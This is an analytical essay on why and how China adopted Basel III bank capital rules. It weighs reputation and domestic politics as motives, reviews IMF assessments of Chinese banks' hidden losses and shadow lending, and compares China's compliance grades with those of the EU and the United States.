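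This does not rule out the first explanation, because a rule that banks already meet when the government adopts it can still restrain lending in the next boom, when spare capital is used up quickly. Suppose a bank starts with the 2010 average capital ratio of 10.1%. Its risk-weighted assets grow by 33% a year, as Chinese lending did in 2009, while profits add 15% a year to its capital. Its ratio falls to 8.7% after one year and 7.6% after two. If it is one of the big banks that need 8.5%, it must raise capital or slow its lending during the second year.

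The internal journals support part of this. Several of the papers Knaack read describe capital and similar rules as tools for stabilising the whole economy, a purpose Western regulators had not traditionally used them for. But that doesn't prove the technocrats chose strict Basel rules to beat the generalists.

The history of the timetable is a better test. It also shows that two sources that seem to contradict each other were describing different documents. Knaack writes that China demanded full compliance by the end of 2016, two years before the global deadline. The Basel Committee's reviewers wrote in 2013 that China's rules followed the Committee's own schedule.

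| | Start | Full compliance, biggest banks | Full compliance, other banks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basel III | January 2013 | End of 2018 | End of 2018 |
| China's plan of April 2011 | January 2012 | End of 2013 | End of 2016 |
| China's final timetable of December 2012 | January 2013 | End of 2018 | End of 2018 |

The early dates come from guidance that the CBRC published on 27 April 2011, which Clifford Chance summarises. Even that plan allowed banks to ask for extensions, up to the end of 2015 for the biggest and 2018 for the rest. In June 2012 the government dropped the early start and announced that the rules would apply from 1 January 2013, in line with other countries. *Risk.net*'s report *China abandons early adoption plan for Basel III* attributes the change to worries about the eurozone and growth at home. On 7 December 2012 the CBRC followed with a detailed timetable that gave all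 commercial banks six years, according to GlobalCapital's *Red tape roundup*. The reviewers were therefore right about the rules in force. Knaack knew that China had dropped the 2012 start, but he used the 2016 deadline from the abandoned plan.

China did stay ahead of Basel on two points. Its 4% leverage ratio took effect in January 2012, when Basel was still monitoring the measure. China also phased in the conservation buffer early: its first target for the biggest banks, 6.5% by the end of 2013, included the first 0.5% of the buffer on top of the 5% minimum and a 1% surcharge for systemically important banks.

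The delay weakens the claim that technocrats were using Basel to hold back the generalists. In early 2012 the economy was growing at 8.1%, its slowest pace in two years. The State Council said it wanted a schedule that "helps maintain appropriate credit growth", Shine reported. So the government put credit ahead of the early deadline when growth slowed. The technocrats kept the final requirements of 8.5% core capital and 11.5% total capital for the biggest banks, but the deadline moved back several years. That looks more like a compromise between the two camps than a victory for either. It also fits a simpler explanation, that a single government wanted both safe banks and fast growth, and gave growth more weight when the economy slowed.

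### A good name abroad, and a small American bank

Knaack emphasizes reputation most. Chinese banks wanted to expand overseas, which required loans from investors and licenses from foreign regulators. Their record was a poor recommendation, since they had needed two rescues in the previous 15 years. Approval from their own regulator did little to reassure outsiders, because the Chinese state was both the regulator and the majority owner. Following an international standard, with foreigners checking compliance, was one of the few ways the banks could reassure them.

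Knaack gives the most direct explanation of why China went further than the standard required. Knaack thinks that meeting the standard would not have been enough because foreigners doubted the numbers Chinese banks reported. If an investor suspects that Chinese banks overstate their capital ratio by half a percentage point, a bank has to report 7.5% for the investor to believe 7%.

Chinese regulators also had a reputation to build. The mainland official Knaack interviewed called the motive "international" and imagined foreign colleagues concluding that "the Chinese regulators really made a lot of progress". A Hong Kong regulator said that the mainland hoped to be taken more seriously than other developing countries. In a separate survey published in 2007, Chinese bank managers gave reputation as one reason for preparing for Basel II. In 2015 an executive director of India's central bank said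 openly that a reputation for lower standards would put Indian banks at a disadvantage, especially now that the Committee published its peer reviews.

Knaack's main example is the purchase of the US branches of Hong Kong's Bank of East Asia by Industrial and Commercial Bank of China (ICBC), China's largest bank. In his account, ICBC tried to buy them in 2011, and the Federal Reserve blocked the deal because of concerns about Chinese regulation. The Americans changed their minds in the summer of 2012, just as the CBRC was issuing rules stricter than Basel III. If this were right, it would be an excellent example of a foreign regulator rewarding China for exceeding a common standard.

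The documents suggest that ICBC waited about 16 months for approval and was not refused first. The company agreed in January 2011 to pay $140 million for 80% of the bank, according to IOL's *Fed clears China's first US bank takeover*. The Federal Reserve invited public comments on the application that April and approved it on 9 May 2012. Its order does not mention an earlier refusal. Knaack's source for the "block" is a *Financial Times* article of 22 January 2011, "ICBC Near Deal for US Bank Network". That is too early to document a rejection, because the application was still open for comment three months later.

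The approval also came a month before China issued its Basel III rules, and almost eight months before they took effect. The Federal Reserve's *Order Approving Acquisition of Shares of a Bank* (2012) describes Chinese capital rules as based on Basel I, with some parts of Basel II, and compares ICBC's capital with the Basel I minimum. It notes that the Chinese authorities had helped draft Basel III and that the CBRC supported the framework and its timetable, but it does not treat Basel III as already part of Chinese rules. It does list stricter requirements for capital and loan losses among the CBRC's recent improvements, so the direction of Chinese regulation may have helped.

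The Federal Reserve based its decision on a legal test called comprehensive consolidated supervision. American law requires it to consider whether a foreign bank's home regulator oversees the whole group, including subsidiaries abroad. No Chinese bank had passed this test before. Jones Day's *Federal Reserve Approves First Chinese Acquisition of a US Bank* (2012) explains that the Federal Reserve had previously found only that the Chinese authorities were "actively working" towards such supervision. This time it reviewed the CBRC's inspections, its powers to punish banks and its staff training. American regulators had also attended a meeting that the CBRC hosted in November 2009 for ICBC's supervisors from several countries, and the two sides had signed a statement on sharing information.

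Outside review played a part in this. The Federal Reserve measured China against the Basel Core Principles, a separate set of standards for the quality of supervision, and quoted at length from an IMF assessment that rated China's overall compliance with them satisfactory. So Knaack was right that a good international report could help a Chinese bank get into the United States, but the report that helped was the IMF's assessment of how China supervised its banks. The Committee had not yet reviewed China's capital rules, and the extra half point of capital can't have been decisive.

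Diplomacy may have helped too. The approval came less than a week after the two governments had begun economic talks in Beijing, according to domain-b's *ICBC enters US market with acquisition Bank of East Asia’s US unit* (2012). Cleary Gottlieb's *Federal Reserve “CCS” Determinations Open Door to Chinese Acquisitions of U.S. Banks* (2012) reports that the Federal Reserve made the same finding in the same week for Bank of China and Agricultural Bank of China, which wanted to open branches. Three first-time findings in one week look like more than routine processing. The legal order doesn't mention diplomacy, but a regulator would be unlikely to record a diplomatic favour there, so the omission doesn't rule one out. Any favour would have been small, since the American bank had 13 branches and assets of $780 million, about 0.03% of ICBC's $2.5 trillion.

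Another problem with the argument from reputation is that China's top grade from the Committee may not have impressed the people it was meant to impress. The American regulator whom Knaack quotes said that everyone he or she knew viewed Chinese data with "a great degree of scepticism", and doubted that bad loans were as low as China reported. The interview took place in June 2014, nine months after the Committee had published the grade, so the grade had not convinced this regulator. A higher capital ratio would not have helped much either, since a bank calculates it from the same loan figures that the regulator distrusted. This is only one person's opinion, however, and the regulator admitted to having no personal experience of the matter.

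### Where China held back

China did not treat every financial standard this way. In 2011 the Financial Stability Board proposed common rules for shadow banking, or lending through firms and products outside ordinary bank regulation. The Board had succeeded the Financial Stability Forum and included many of the same officials. Knaack found little enthusiasm for the rules in Beijing, and Chinese scholars and officials wrote papers arguing that the international approach did not suit Chinese conditions. Knaack thinks the rules would have been expensive for China and done little for its image.

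The global bodies were reluctant to change their definition of shadow banking to suit developing countries, so the Chinese authorities relabelled their own industry rather than reject the rules outright. According to *From shadow banking to digital financial inclusion* (Knaack and Gruin, 2018), officials began to speak of "fintech" and "financial inclusion", which sounded respectable abroad. This is closer to what Walter had seen in China's neighbours than anything in China's handling of the capital rules. A review that compares texts can easily miss this tactic, because the reviewer has to know which activities the text ought to cover.

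Loss-absorbing debt is a second example. When a very large bank fails, the authorities can protect taxpayers by cancelling some of its bonds or turning them into shares, if it has issued enough of the right kind. In November 2015 the Financial Stability Board agreed that capital and such debt together must reach 16% of risk-weighted assets at the world's most important banks by 2019, and 18% by 2022. Banks from emerging economies got until 2025 and 2028 to reach the same levels, or less time if their home bond markets grew fast enough. All the emerging-economy banks on the Board's list of important banks were Chinese, so in practice the exception applied only to Chinese banks.

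Chinese regulators had no objection to the idea itself. According to Clifford Chance, the CBRC's 2011 plan would have required systemically important banks to issue "self-rescue bonds". The difficulty was the size of the requirement. Chinese banks' total capital averaged 13% of risk-weighted assets in 2012, so a requirement of 16% or 18% would have forced the biggest banks to sell a lot of new debt.

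Knaack concedes that one country's response to one standard can't prove or disprove any theory, but with three standards we can at least see what varied. Socialisation is hard to reconcile with the pattern, because officials who had absorbed their colleagues' values from regular meetings would not have applied them only where compliance was cheap. Cost fits all three cases. Reputation also fits the capital rules and shadow banking, since capital ratios are public and easy to compare while shadow banking is obscure. Loss-absorbing debt separates the two explanations somewhat, because it was expensive but also highly visible, and it concerned the banks that most needed a good name abroad. China took the extra years it was offered, which it would have had good reason to decline if reputation had been the stronger motive.

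Comparisons with other countries could separate the explanations further. *Regulatory interdependence in global finance* (2020), the draft introduction to a book edited by E. Jones, examines why some developing countries adopt Basel standards and others do not, and points to the combination of domestic politics and each country's connections to global finance. That is broadly compatible with Knaack's account of China, in which ambitious banks and ambitious regulators happened to want the same thing.

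### Little influence over the text

China was a new and relatively weak member and did little to shape Basel III, so it probably didn't comply because it had helped to write the rules. David Kempthorne, whose work Knaack endorses, argued that China did not yet have large enough markets or expert enough regulators, the usual sources of influence over financial standards. Andreas Nölke, a German political scientist, describes China's role in the negotiations as "mainstream". China did not take positions that seriously contradicted those of the United States or Britain, although its banking system was very different from theirs.

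China gets slightly more credit for shaping the rules in official accounts. The Federal Reserve wrote in its ICBC order that China's central bank and the CBRC had "actively participated" in drafting Basel III. But officials can attend every meeting and comment on every draft without changing the result, and the Federal Reserve named no provision in the order that exists because China asked for it.

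Knaack suggests that China complied partly to gain influence later. In a committee without votes, members listen to those with large markets or a record of following the rules, and China could gain influence only through the second. It is uncertain whether complying had this effect. *Tailoring for Development*, by Gruin, Knaack and Xu, describes China's growing influence on financial rules since the crisis, but the global bodies gave developing countries little of what they wanted on shadow banking.

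China has behaved differently in fields where it was stronger. Knaack cites research from 2006 showing that China used the size of its home market to influence international standards outside finance, much as Drezner would expect. In *International Financial Regulation and China* (2019), the legal scholar David Zaring calls China a distinctive test of whether developing countries will accept a system that others have largely devised. China accepted that system's rules on bank capital when it had few means of getting anything else. Basel III is therefore weak evidence of how China would negotiate a standard in a field where it was roughly equal to the United States.

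### Compliance for show?

Nölke also sees rival factions behind Chinese bank regulation, but according to Knaack, he thinks China only pretended to implement Basel III, and that the pretence served to keep the generalists happy. In this view, the technocrats could have strict rules on paper as long as the banks kept lending where politicians wanted.

Knaack replies that Nölke has more suspicion than evidence. He adds that faking compliance had become harder because the G20 and the IMF had strengthened their peer reviews, and China had brought its accounting standards close to international ones since 2005. Listed companies, including the big banks, had to meet international accounting and auditing requirements, although Knaack admits that they had only recently begun to do so more reliably.

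Nölke may have had little evidence, but the safeguards Knaack mentions could not have supplied much either, which weakens this reply. The Committee's reviewers had no mandate to check loan classification, where a bank would hide its losses. Knaack himself says he can't judge whether Chinese banks and officials were able to "cook the books". His own theory is also compatible with Nölke's, since a government that complies to impress foreigners has much less reason to comply where foreigners don't look.

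The two explanations predict different behaviour by banks. If Knaack is right, banks short of capital should have raised more of it or lent less, and their bad loans should have been roughly as large as they reported. If Nölke is right, capital ratios should have looked sound while risky loans went unreported or moved to where the rules did not apply. Interviews with regulators can't show which explanation is right, but the banks' accounts and lending records might.

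## Whether the rules changed how Chinese banks behave

The peer reviews established that China had written Basel III into its rules, but not whether the regulator enforces those rules or whether they make Chinese banks safer. Even enforced rules may achieve little if banks move their risks elsewhere. The IMF and the World Bank have examined both questions three times, with far more access than the peer reviewers had. On their evidence, the largest banks are fairly strong, and the authorities have closed some of the ways around the rules. But the government has also let banks delay admitting losses, which makes the reported capital ratios hard to trust.

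### What the IMF and the World Bank found

A country whose financial system matters to the rest of the world must undergo a joint assessment at least every five years, according to the IMF (2011). China's third assessment came almost eight years after its second, according to the Bank of Finland's *IMF sees China's financial sector risks elevated and still rising* (BOFIT, 2025).

The first assessment took place in the second half of 2010, before China had adopted Basel III. The IMF called the system robust overall but warned that rapid lending could lead to bad loans and that credit was moving to shadow banks and off banks' balance sheets. The assessors and the Chinese authorities also stress-tested the 17 largest banks. Most could withstand a single shock, such as a fall in property prices, but several shocks at once could severely damage the system, according to the IMF's *Press Release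 No. 11/409*.

In February 2017 three assessors spent just under three weeks in China grading its bank supervision against the 29 Basel Core Principles. They read supervisory files and met officials, banks and auditors, though they did not have time to study the documents as fully as they wanted. The IMF published 16 grades of "compliant", 11 of "largely compliant" and two of "materially non-compliant". The grades that matter most here are these:

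| Subject | Grade in 2017 |
|---|---|
| Capital adequacy | Compliant |
| Problem loans and reserves against them | Largely compliant |
| Lending to a bank's own shareholders and affiliates | Largely compliant |
| Independence and resources of the regulator | Materially non-compliant |
| Control over who owns a bank | Materially non-compliant |

China therefore got the top grade for its capital rules from a second set of outsiders, who also gave it one of the lowest grades for the independence of the agency that enforces them. The State Council could overturn the CBRC's decisions, and the law did not require the government to explain publicly why it had dismissed the CBRC's chair. The CBRC also could not decide how many people to employ, and its staff had not grown for a decade, while bank lending had grown enormously. The assessors doubted that the regulator could always put the safety of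 banks first if the government wanted growth or social protection, but they found no concrete evidence that it had sacrificed safety in this way.

The pressure came when the property market collapsed in 2021. The third team visited China four times in 2023 and 2024, and the IMF's *Financial System Stability Assessment* (2025) describes risks as "elevated and rising". It says the 2017 findings on independence are still broadly valid, although China has since replaced the regulator. Officials still intervene in weak banks before formally declaring them unviable, often for social or developmental reasons, and use the state's many holdings in the financial sector to spread the losses. The Chinese authorities replied that their regulators can act decisively and independently, and that other countries also balance stability against economic development.

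An implicit guarantee is the belief that the state will rescue a borrower or an investor although it has never promised to. This matters for bank capital because a lender who expects a rescue has little reason to check whether the bank or the borrower is sound. In 2017 the IMF's executive directors asked China to reduce these guarantees for both financial institutions and state-owned firms (IMF 2017). The 2025 assessors tested for them indirectly, with data from the 31 mainland provinces, and found that companies that borrow on behalf of local governments paid less interest where the provincial government was in better financial shape. One would expect this if lenders count on the province to pay.

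### How a bank can meet its ratio while its risks grow

The example bank from the beginning has 50 in government bonds, 50 in loans to companies and 4 of capital, so its ratio is 8%, exactly the minimum.

Suppose a bank has 4 of capital and 50 in loans, a capital ratio of 8%. It packages 10 of the loans into a wealth management product, sells that to savers, and lends the 10 it receives to new companies. It still has 50 in loans on its books, so its ratio is still 8%. If the savers bear the losses on the product, the bank's risk has not changed. But they bought the product at their bank and may expect the bank to repay them whatever happens, and a bank that fears for its reputation will do so. It then carries the risk of 60 in loans on 4 of capital, a ratio of 6.7%, which its accounts don't show.

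Banks can also use trust companies to reduce the capital they need. The trust lends 10 to a property developer, a second bank guarantees the trust's claim, and our bank buys that claim. If our bank can record it as a claim on the second bank, China's 2013 rules give it a risk weight of 25% instead of 100%. The bank then needs 0.2 of capital instead of 0.8 for what is really a loan to a developer.

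Chinese banks did a lot of this general kind of business. The 2017 assessors described a shift from ordinary loans towards structured products, off-balance-sheet lending and investments routed through other banks. In late 2016 the CBRC issued guidelines and proposals to control these activities. The assessors praised this, but the IMF noted that banks had needed reminders to treat such investments as credit risks.

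A bank can also keep loans on its books and not admit that they have gone bad. Suppose a company owes our bank 2 and will repay only 1.

| What the bank does | Capital | Risk-weighted assets | Capital ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the loan down to 1 | 3 | 49 | 6.1% |
| Makes a new loan of 2 to repay the old one | 4 | 50 | 8.0% |
| Sells the loan to another company for 2 | 4 | 48 | 8.3% |

A bank that honestly reports a bad loan falls below the minimum capital requirement, while a bank that renews the loan still meets it. A bank that sells the loan at full price even appears to have become safer.

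Chinese rules let banks delay classifying some loans as bad. Under international guidance, collateral should play no direct part in that decision, because a borrower who has stopped paying is in trouble whatever the bank can seize. In 2017 Chinese banks could still put a loan more than 90 days overdue in the milder "special mention" category if they held good collateral. For loans to small businesses, the limit was 180 days. The CBRC estimated that the collateral rule affected only a small share of loans, but the assessors said it made rising credit risk difficult to see and could leave banks with smaller reserves. The IMF says China has since tightened its classification rules, but it still wants China to phase out the remaining exceptions.

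The buyers in the last row of the table are asset management companies, like the four that took over the state banks' bad loans in 1999. There are now 59 besides those four. Banks may sell bad loans only to these companies, and neither the prices nor the amounts the companies later recover are public. The 2025 assessors suspected that some of the prices were too high. They could not prove it without the data, but the secrecy is hard to justify, because fair prices would be good publicity for the banks.

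The capital rules do not cover China's policy banks. The Basel Committee's *Assessment of Basel III regulations* (2013) explains that the Ministry of Finance owns these banks, approves their business plans and covers their losses. Their risky loans therefore threaten taxpayers more than depositors. If a policy bank takes over a doubtful project from a commercial bank, the commercial bank's capital ratio improves, but the country has just as much bad lending as before.

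### The crackdown on shadow banking

The wealth management and trust business peaked around the time of the second assessment. In 2017 investment products of all kinds, including banks' wealth management products, trusts and ordinary funds, held assets worth 130% of China's annual output. The IMF now puts them at 95%.

These figures are only a rough guide to shadow banking, because they include many harmless funds and leave out some risky lending through banks' own investment accounts. The drop is also measured relative to the economy, which grew by about half between 2017 and 2023, so the amount in yuan probably rose slightly. The authorities stopped the sector from outgrowing the economy, which is a smaller change than the percentage drop makes it look, but still a big one after the earlier boom.

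The main measure, a 2018 reform, put similar products under similar rules and targeted the practices that had made them dangerous. Product managers had been guaranteeing returns, pooling money from different products and hiding risky assets behind several layers of investments. The assessors credit the reform with loosening the links between banks and other lenders, and they consider the sector less risky than in 2017.

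China's restrictions on wealth management products are the best evidence that its bank rules are not only for show. These products helped banks look safer than they were. A government that cared only about the reported ratios would have had no reason to restrict a business that made those ratios look better, especially since this cut off credit to companies that depended on it.

The crackdown did not end the practice. Medium-sized banks, which operate nationally or in one city, still hold more than 10% of their assets as "other investment". Part of that money finances risky borrowers through non-bank firms. Trust companies have also run into trouble again, and savers have pulled money out of some funds.

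### The loans that never go bad

The banks' largest doubtful loans today are mostly on their books, where the capital rules do apply. Chinese local governments long faced limits on their own borrowing, so they set up companies to borrow for roads, housing and other projects. These local government financing vehicles depended heavily on land sales, which collapsed with the property market. At the end of 2023 they owed the equivalent of about 46% of China's annual output, and banks held three-quarters of the debt. The 2025 assessors estimated that 39–46% of the debt needed restructuring before the borrowers could service it.

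If the doubtful debt is spread evenly among the lenders, the banks' share is 13–16% of output. In 2023, Chinese banks reported that 1.6% of their loans were bad. Their total lending is about twice annual output, according to BOFIT's *Profitability down for China's banking sector* (2026), so the reported bad loans come to roughly 3% of output. The two figures measure different things, because a loan that needs easier terms is not a total loss and some of the debt is bonds. Even so, the gap is hard to reconcile with the banks being as healthy as they report.

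The gap comes from what the IMF calls loss deferral. A bank gives the borrower more time or a lower interest rate, so the loan is no longer overdue and the reported share of bad loans stays below 2%, as it has for years. Regulators have permitted some of this. The assessors calculated that in the extreme case where banks wrote off all the unsustainable debt, their capital ratios would fall by about 2.9 percentage points. Most large banks could absorb this, but some local banks could not. The danger is slower and less visible, because banks tie up money in borrowers that can't repay, earn little interest on it and have less to lend to better borrowers.

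The Chinese authorities said that the IMF's figure for the debt does not match their own data and overstates the risk, and that the calculations leave out asset sales and support from local governments. They also said that the measures they took in September 2024 had helped to contain the risks. They may be right, but they did not give the IMF team the figures needed to confirm it. The team received confidential data on the 55 largest banks, but it never learned how much each bank had lent to the local government companies or to property developers, the borrowers that worried it most. The authorities also did not allow the team to publish the numerical results of two analyses, one of falling prices and the other of lending to small businesses, because they considered the results outside the agreement on confidential data.

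### A bank whose ratio meant nothing

Baoshang Bank shows how far a reported capital ratio can be from the truth. The authorities took over the regional bank, based in Inner Mongolia, in May 2019. Its last published capital ratio, for September 2017, was about 9.5%, above Basel's minimum of 8%. After that it stopped publishing accounts. When a Beijing court declared it bankrupt in February 2021, it owed roughly 200 billion yuan (about US$30 billion) more than it owned. By comparison, the fund that insures deposits at all Chinese banks held US$17 billion at the end of 2019.

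Tomorrow Group, a private conglomerate, controlled about 89% of Baoshang's shares through a web of companies and had used the bank to lend to itself, and most of that money was gone. In 2017, two years before the takeover, the assessors had pointed out weaknesses that make this kind of control and lending possible. The CBRC had to approve anyone who bought more than 5% of a bank directly, but not someone who gained control through other companies, and it did not systematically collect the names of the people behind the shareholders. A bank could also lend its related parties a combined total of up to half its capital, a limit the assessors thought too high.

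The capital rules could not have caught this, because Baoshang's loans were worthless, which made its capital ratio wrong. The supervisors were at fault for not asking where the money went. Baoshang was also only one bank, plundered by its owner, so its case is weak evidence about the big state banks. But China has some 4,000 banks, and the 2025 assessors had little information about the small ones, including many that experts consider the weakest. The insurance fund has since shrunk to US$8.8 billion, against a target of about US$224 billion, because the authorities have drawn on it heavily to deal with troubled institutions.

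Reported ratios have misled people in other countries too. Silicon Valley Bank in the United States looked well capitalised until shortly before it failed in 2023, partly because it did not have to deduct losses on many of its bonds from its capital. Chinese banks value about 70% of their bonds in a similar way, at the purchase price adjusted over time, and would have to recognise any losses if they had to sell quickly.

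### Are the banks safer?

Chinese banks appear to have more capital than when Basel III began. Their total capital ratio averaged 13% in 2012. In early 2025 it was 15.3%, according to AMRO, which monitors the economies of East and Southeast Asia. AMRO says the banking system is solid partly because of stricter regulation. Banks also reduced their direct exposure to property from over 13.3% in 2021 to 10.4% in 2024.

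Most of the increase seems to come from forms of capital weaker than common equity, which is shareholders' money. Common equity averaged 10% of risk-weighted assets in 2012 and 10.7% at the 55 largest banks in 2023, though the two samples differ. The IMF finds that Chinese banks use a lot of Tier 2 capital by international standards.

The state also paid for part of the increase. According to AMRO, it has put more than 1 trillion yuan into large and small banks. BBVA Research's *China Banking Monitor* (2026) links the government's support for the large banks to their profitability, which has fallen to a historic low. According to BOFIT, Chinese banks earned 2.4 trillion yuan in 2025 on 276 trillion yuan of loans, so losing 1% of those loans would have more than wiped out the year's profit. The rules did bring capital into China's banks, but it came largely from taxpayers, as it had in 1998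 and 2003.

Stress tests are a better guide to safety than a ratio in a quiet year. The 2025 assessors modeled a severe recession that left the economy 8.2 percentage points below its expected path after two years. Under that scenario, the average common equity ratio of the 55 largest banks would fall to 8.2% by the end of 2026, still above the 5% minimum. The six big state banks would average 9.7%, and the city banks 5.4%. Twelve of the 55 would fall below the minimum, and 31 would miss their full requirement, which includes extra buffers. Bringing those 31 up to the full requirement would cost 2.5% of a year's output, which would be expensive but affordable for the government.

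This result sounds better than the first assessment's, in which a combination of shocks threatened the whole system, but the tests used different banks and methods. The new test also started from the banks' own reports. If the banks have many hidden bad loans, they would enter the recession with less capital than the assessors assumed. The team warned that it may have underestimated the risks because of the missing details. It also noticed that the five largest banks, which now use their own models, report rather low risk-weighted assets for their size, but it had too little data to find out why.

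It is also hard to say how much of the banks' strength is due to Basel III. They met its capital requirements before the rules took effect, and the state would probably have supported them anyway. Supervision is the strongest link between the rules and the banks' behaviour. The 2017 assessors reported that the CBRC made the large banks plan their capital years ahead and informally expected banks to pay out only about 30% of their profits as dividends, so they could build up reserves.

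### Mock compliance or real rules with gaps

Up to about 2018, the regulator inspected and fined banks and pressed them to classify loans correctly, and the government restricted the shadow lending that had helped them avoid the rules. These actions do not fit the idea of mock compliance, which implies that the government meant to let banks evade the rules. Banks kept finding new ways around the rules, as banks do everywhere.

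Since the property market collapsed, banks have been putting off losses with the regulator's consent, which is harder to defend. This leaves the written standard unchanged but gives banks more leeway in the numbers they use to meet it. The government has an obvious reason to want this, because recognising the losses would force banks to raise capital or lend less in a weak economy. It similarly postponed the new Basel III requirements in 2012 because growth had slowed.

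Other governments have done this too. The IMF acknowledged that many countries face a conflict between keeping banks safe and pursuing other goals, but thought it could be sharper in China, where the state owns many of the banks and uses them to carry out its policies. On balance, "real rules with gaps" describes China better than "mock compliance". But a large gap that the government keeps open on purpose has much the same effect as mock compliance, whatever it intended when it adopted the rules.

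Data on individual banks could settle much of this by allowing a comparison of banks that barely meet the capital requirement with banks well above it. If the rules work, banks near the minimum should issue shares or cut back on risky loans. If compliance is mostly for show, they should move more of their lending into "other investment" and sell more bad loans at generous prices. The comparison should exclude banks that the state has just recapitalised.

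The asset management companies' purchases of bad loans could provide a second test. In the clean-up that began in 1999, the companies paid full face value for the loans and recovered little of it. If they are again paying far more than they recover, the banks' reported losses are too low. The IMF has asked China to publish what the companies pay and what they recover.

Ending the special treatment of doubtful loans on a fixed date, even in a weak economy, would also suggest that the rules had changed how banks behave. That has not happened so far. In February 2026 the IMF (2026) was still recommending that China recognise losses promptly and restructure unsustainable debts of local government companies through insolvency proceedings.

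## How other members treated the same standard, and whether China changed course as rivalry grew

China got a better grade for its version of Basel III than the United States or the European Union, although both had far more say in writing the standard. China also had the final Basel III reforms in force in January 2024, while the Federal Reserve had still not voted on the American version in early December 2026. This is the opposite of what one would expect if rivalry with Washington made a country less likely to follow common rules.

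### Grades for allies and rivals

| | Basel III capital rules in force | Review published | Overall grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 2013 | 2012 | Compliant |
| China | January 2013 | September 2013 | Compliant |
| United States | January 2014 | December 2014 | Largely compliant |
| European Union | January 2014 | December 2014 | Materially non-compliant |
| India | 2013 | 2015 | Compliant (unconfirmed) |

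America's allies were at both ends of the grading scale. Singapore, Switzerland, Brazil, Australia and Canada got the same top grade as China, according to the World Economic Forum's *Why Europe should comply with new banking rules* (2014). The EU had the worst result of all, which gave the Brussels think tank Bruegel the title for its analysis, *The European Union is the global laggard on Basel III*.

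The review teams also mixed allies and rivals. A Canadian led the team that marked the EU down, and one of the team's experts was American, according to the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision. The team that reviewed the United States in 2014 had a Swiss leader and included a Chinese official, a year after American officials had examined China's bank rules.

### Europe protected its small firms and its government bonds

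The Basel Committee's *Assessment of Basel capital regulations in the European Union concluded* (2014) gave eight of the EU's 14 components the top grade and four the next one down. The EU failed on derivatives, where it got the lowest grade, and on the rules for banks that measure credit risk with their own models.

The derivatives problem was that the EU exempted contracts with certain customers from a Basel III capital requirement. A customer may come to owe the bank money on a derivative, so the contract loses value when the customer's finances weaken, even if the customer never defaults. Basel III requires banks to hold capital against that loss.

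The EU reduced the credit-risk capital that banks need for loans to small businesses. Suppose a bank lends 100 to a small firm at a risk weight of 100%. Before Basel III, it needed 8 of capital for that loan. The new conservation buffer of 2.5% raises the requirement to 10.5, but the EU told banks to multiply it by 0.7619, which brings it back to 8. European officials called the reduction a response to local economic conditions, but the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision pointed out that it also covered loans to small firms outside Europe.

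The EU also let banks that used their own risk models exclude government debt from them. The standard formulas give much of this debt a risk weight of zero, while a bank's model would normally give it a small positive weight. The exempted debt made up 9% of the sampled banks' exposures, and the reviewers found that the exemption generally inflated the banks' capital ratios materially.

European officials thanked the reviewers for their rigour but defended most of the European rules. On derivatives, they replied that it made little sense to change European law first, because the Committee had just decided to overhaul its own rule. This was a fair point, but it left the exemption in place.

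China's regulator had closed some 90 gaps during its review, mostly with notices that it could issue itself. The European Commission could not fix the main problems in the EU's rules that way. The European Parliament and the member governments had adopted the rules as legislation in June 2013, and the reviewers thought that the exemptions for derivatives and government debt both needed a change in the law. Part of the difference between the grades therefore comes from how each side makes rules. A regulator that can amend binding rules by notice can more easily fix the gaps reviewers find, whatever its government thinks of the standard.

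### Why the United States lost a grade

The American rules did better. The Basel Committee's *Assessment of Basel capital regulations in the United States concluded* (2014) rates seven of 13 components compliant, four largely compliant and two materially non-compliant.

Congress caused one of the two failures. The Dodd-Frank Act, which it passed after the financial crisis, barred regulators from relying on credit ratings. Basel's method for securitisations, or repackaged loans, used those ratings, so American regulators had to invent a substitute. They argued that their substitute was stricter on average, but the reviewers found that for some large banks it produced much lower risk-weighted assets than Basel's method did.

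The other failure concerned securitisations that banks hold for trading. Basel had allowed a lenient calculation for a limited time, but the United States kept it permanently. This materially affected the capital ratios of a few large banks. American regulators said they were waiting for the Committee to finish reviewing its trading rules.

The United States also got credit for changes it had not yet finalised. American regulators proposed amendments on 18 November 2014, less than three weeks before the Basel Committee published the report, and expected to finalise them the next spring. The reviewers extended their cut-off date to take the amendments into account. The Committee acknowledges that the grade for banks' own credit-risk models would have been lower without these and some related plans. China had issued its main corrections as final notices by the cut-off date for its own review.

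China looks somewhat better in these comparisons than it should, because its banks did simpler business. Of the 20 banks in the European sample, 19 used their own models for credit risk, while no Chinese bank had permission to do so in March 2013. China could therefore copy Basel's chapter on models into its rules without affecting any bank's capital. In Europe, the same chapter determined how much capital the largest banks needed, so they had good reason to argue about it.

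### The long American endgame

The final Basel III reforms of 2017 are a better test, because by then everyone knew what the standard would cost. The Committee postponed its deadline for them to January 2023 during the pandemic. American regulators published their first proposal in 2023.

It would have raised capital requirements steeply. *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (EconoTimes, 2026) puts the increase at 16% for the affected bank groups. *Grossbanken müssen laut Fed künftig weniger Kapital vorhalten* (from the Swiss news site cash.ch) puts it at about 19%. *Recent Regulatory Changes to Bank Capital Requirements* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) gives only 9%, but that may be the figure for a softer version from 2024, since the EconoTimes article attributes 9% to that version.

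Basel did not require all of this. The law firm Debevoise (2026) describes the 2023 proposal as following Basel's structure but "gold-plating" it, for example with higher risk weights for home mortgages and other retail loans. The banks fought the proposal hard, and on 19 March 2026 the regulators withdrew it and proposed a much milder one. The Federal Reserve's board voted six to one to release the new text for public comment, with Michael Barr dissenting, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Regulators release proposals to ease bank capital requirements* (2026).

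People often describe the 2026 plan as a cut in capital, but the Basel part of it is a small increase. Debevoise reproduces the regulators' estimates for the largest bank groups, which add the changes one by one:

| | Change in required common equity |
|---|---|
| Final Basel III reforms alone | +1.4% |
| With a lower surcharge for the eight biggest banks | –2.4% |
| With easier stress tests as well | –4.8% |

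So the United States would adopt most of the Basel package but more than offset its effect by loosening other requirements. This doesn't necessarily break the Basel rules, because members may drop requirements that exceed the minimum. But it means a country can adopt the standard without strengthening its banks.

The American text is stricter than Basel in some places and looser in others. It is stricter in leaving out Basel's lower risk weights for smaller companies and for some well-established infrastructure projects. It is looser in dropping a rule from the 2023 proposal that set minimum collateral for certain loans of securities, which no other major jurisdiction had adopted. The regulators wrote that they would follow Basel only where it improved American rules, did not conflict with American law and suited American banks. They therefore treated the standard as optional, although they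 kept most of it.

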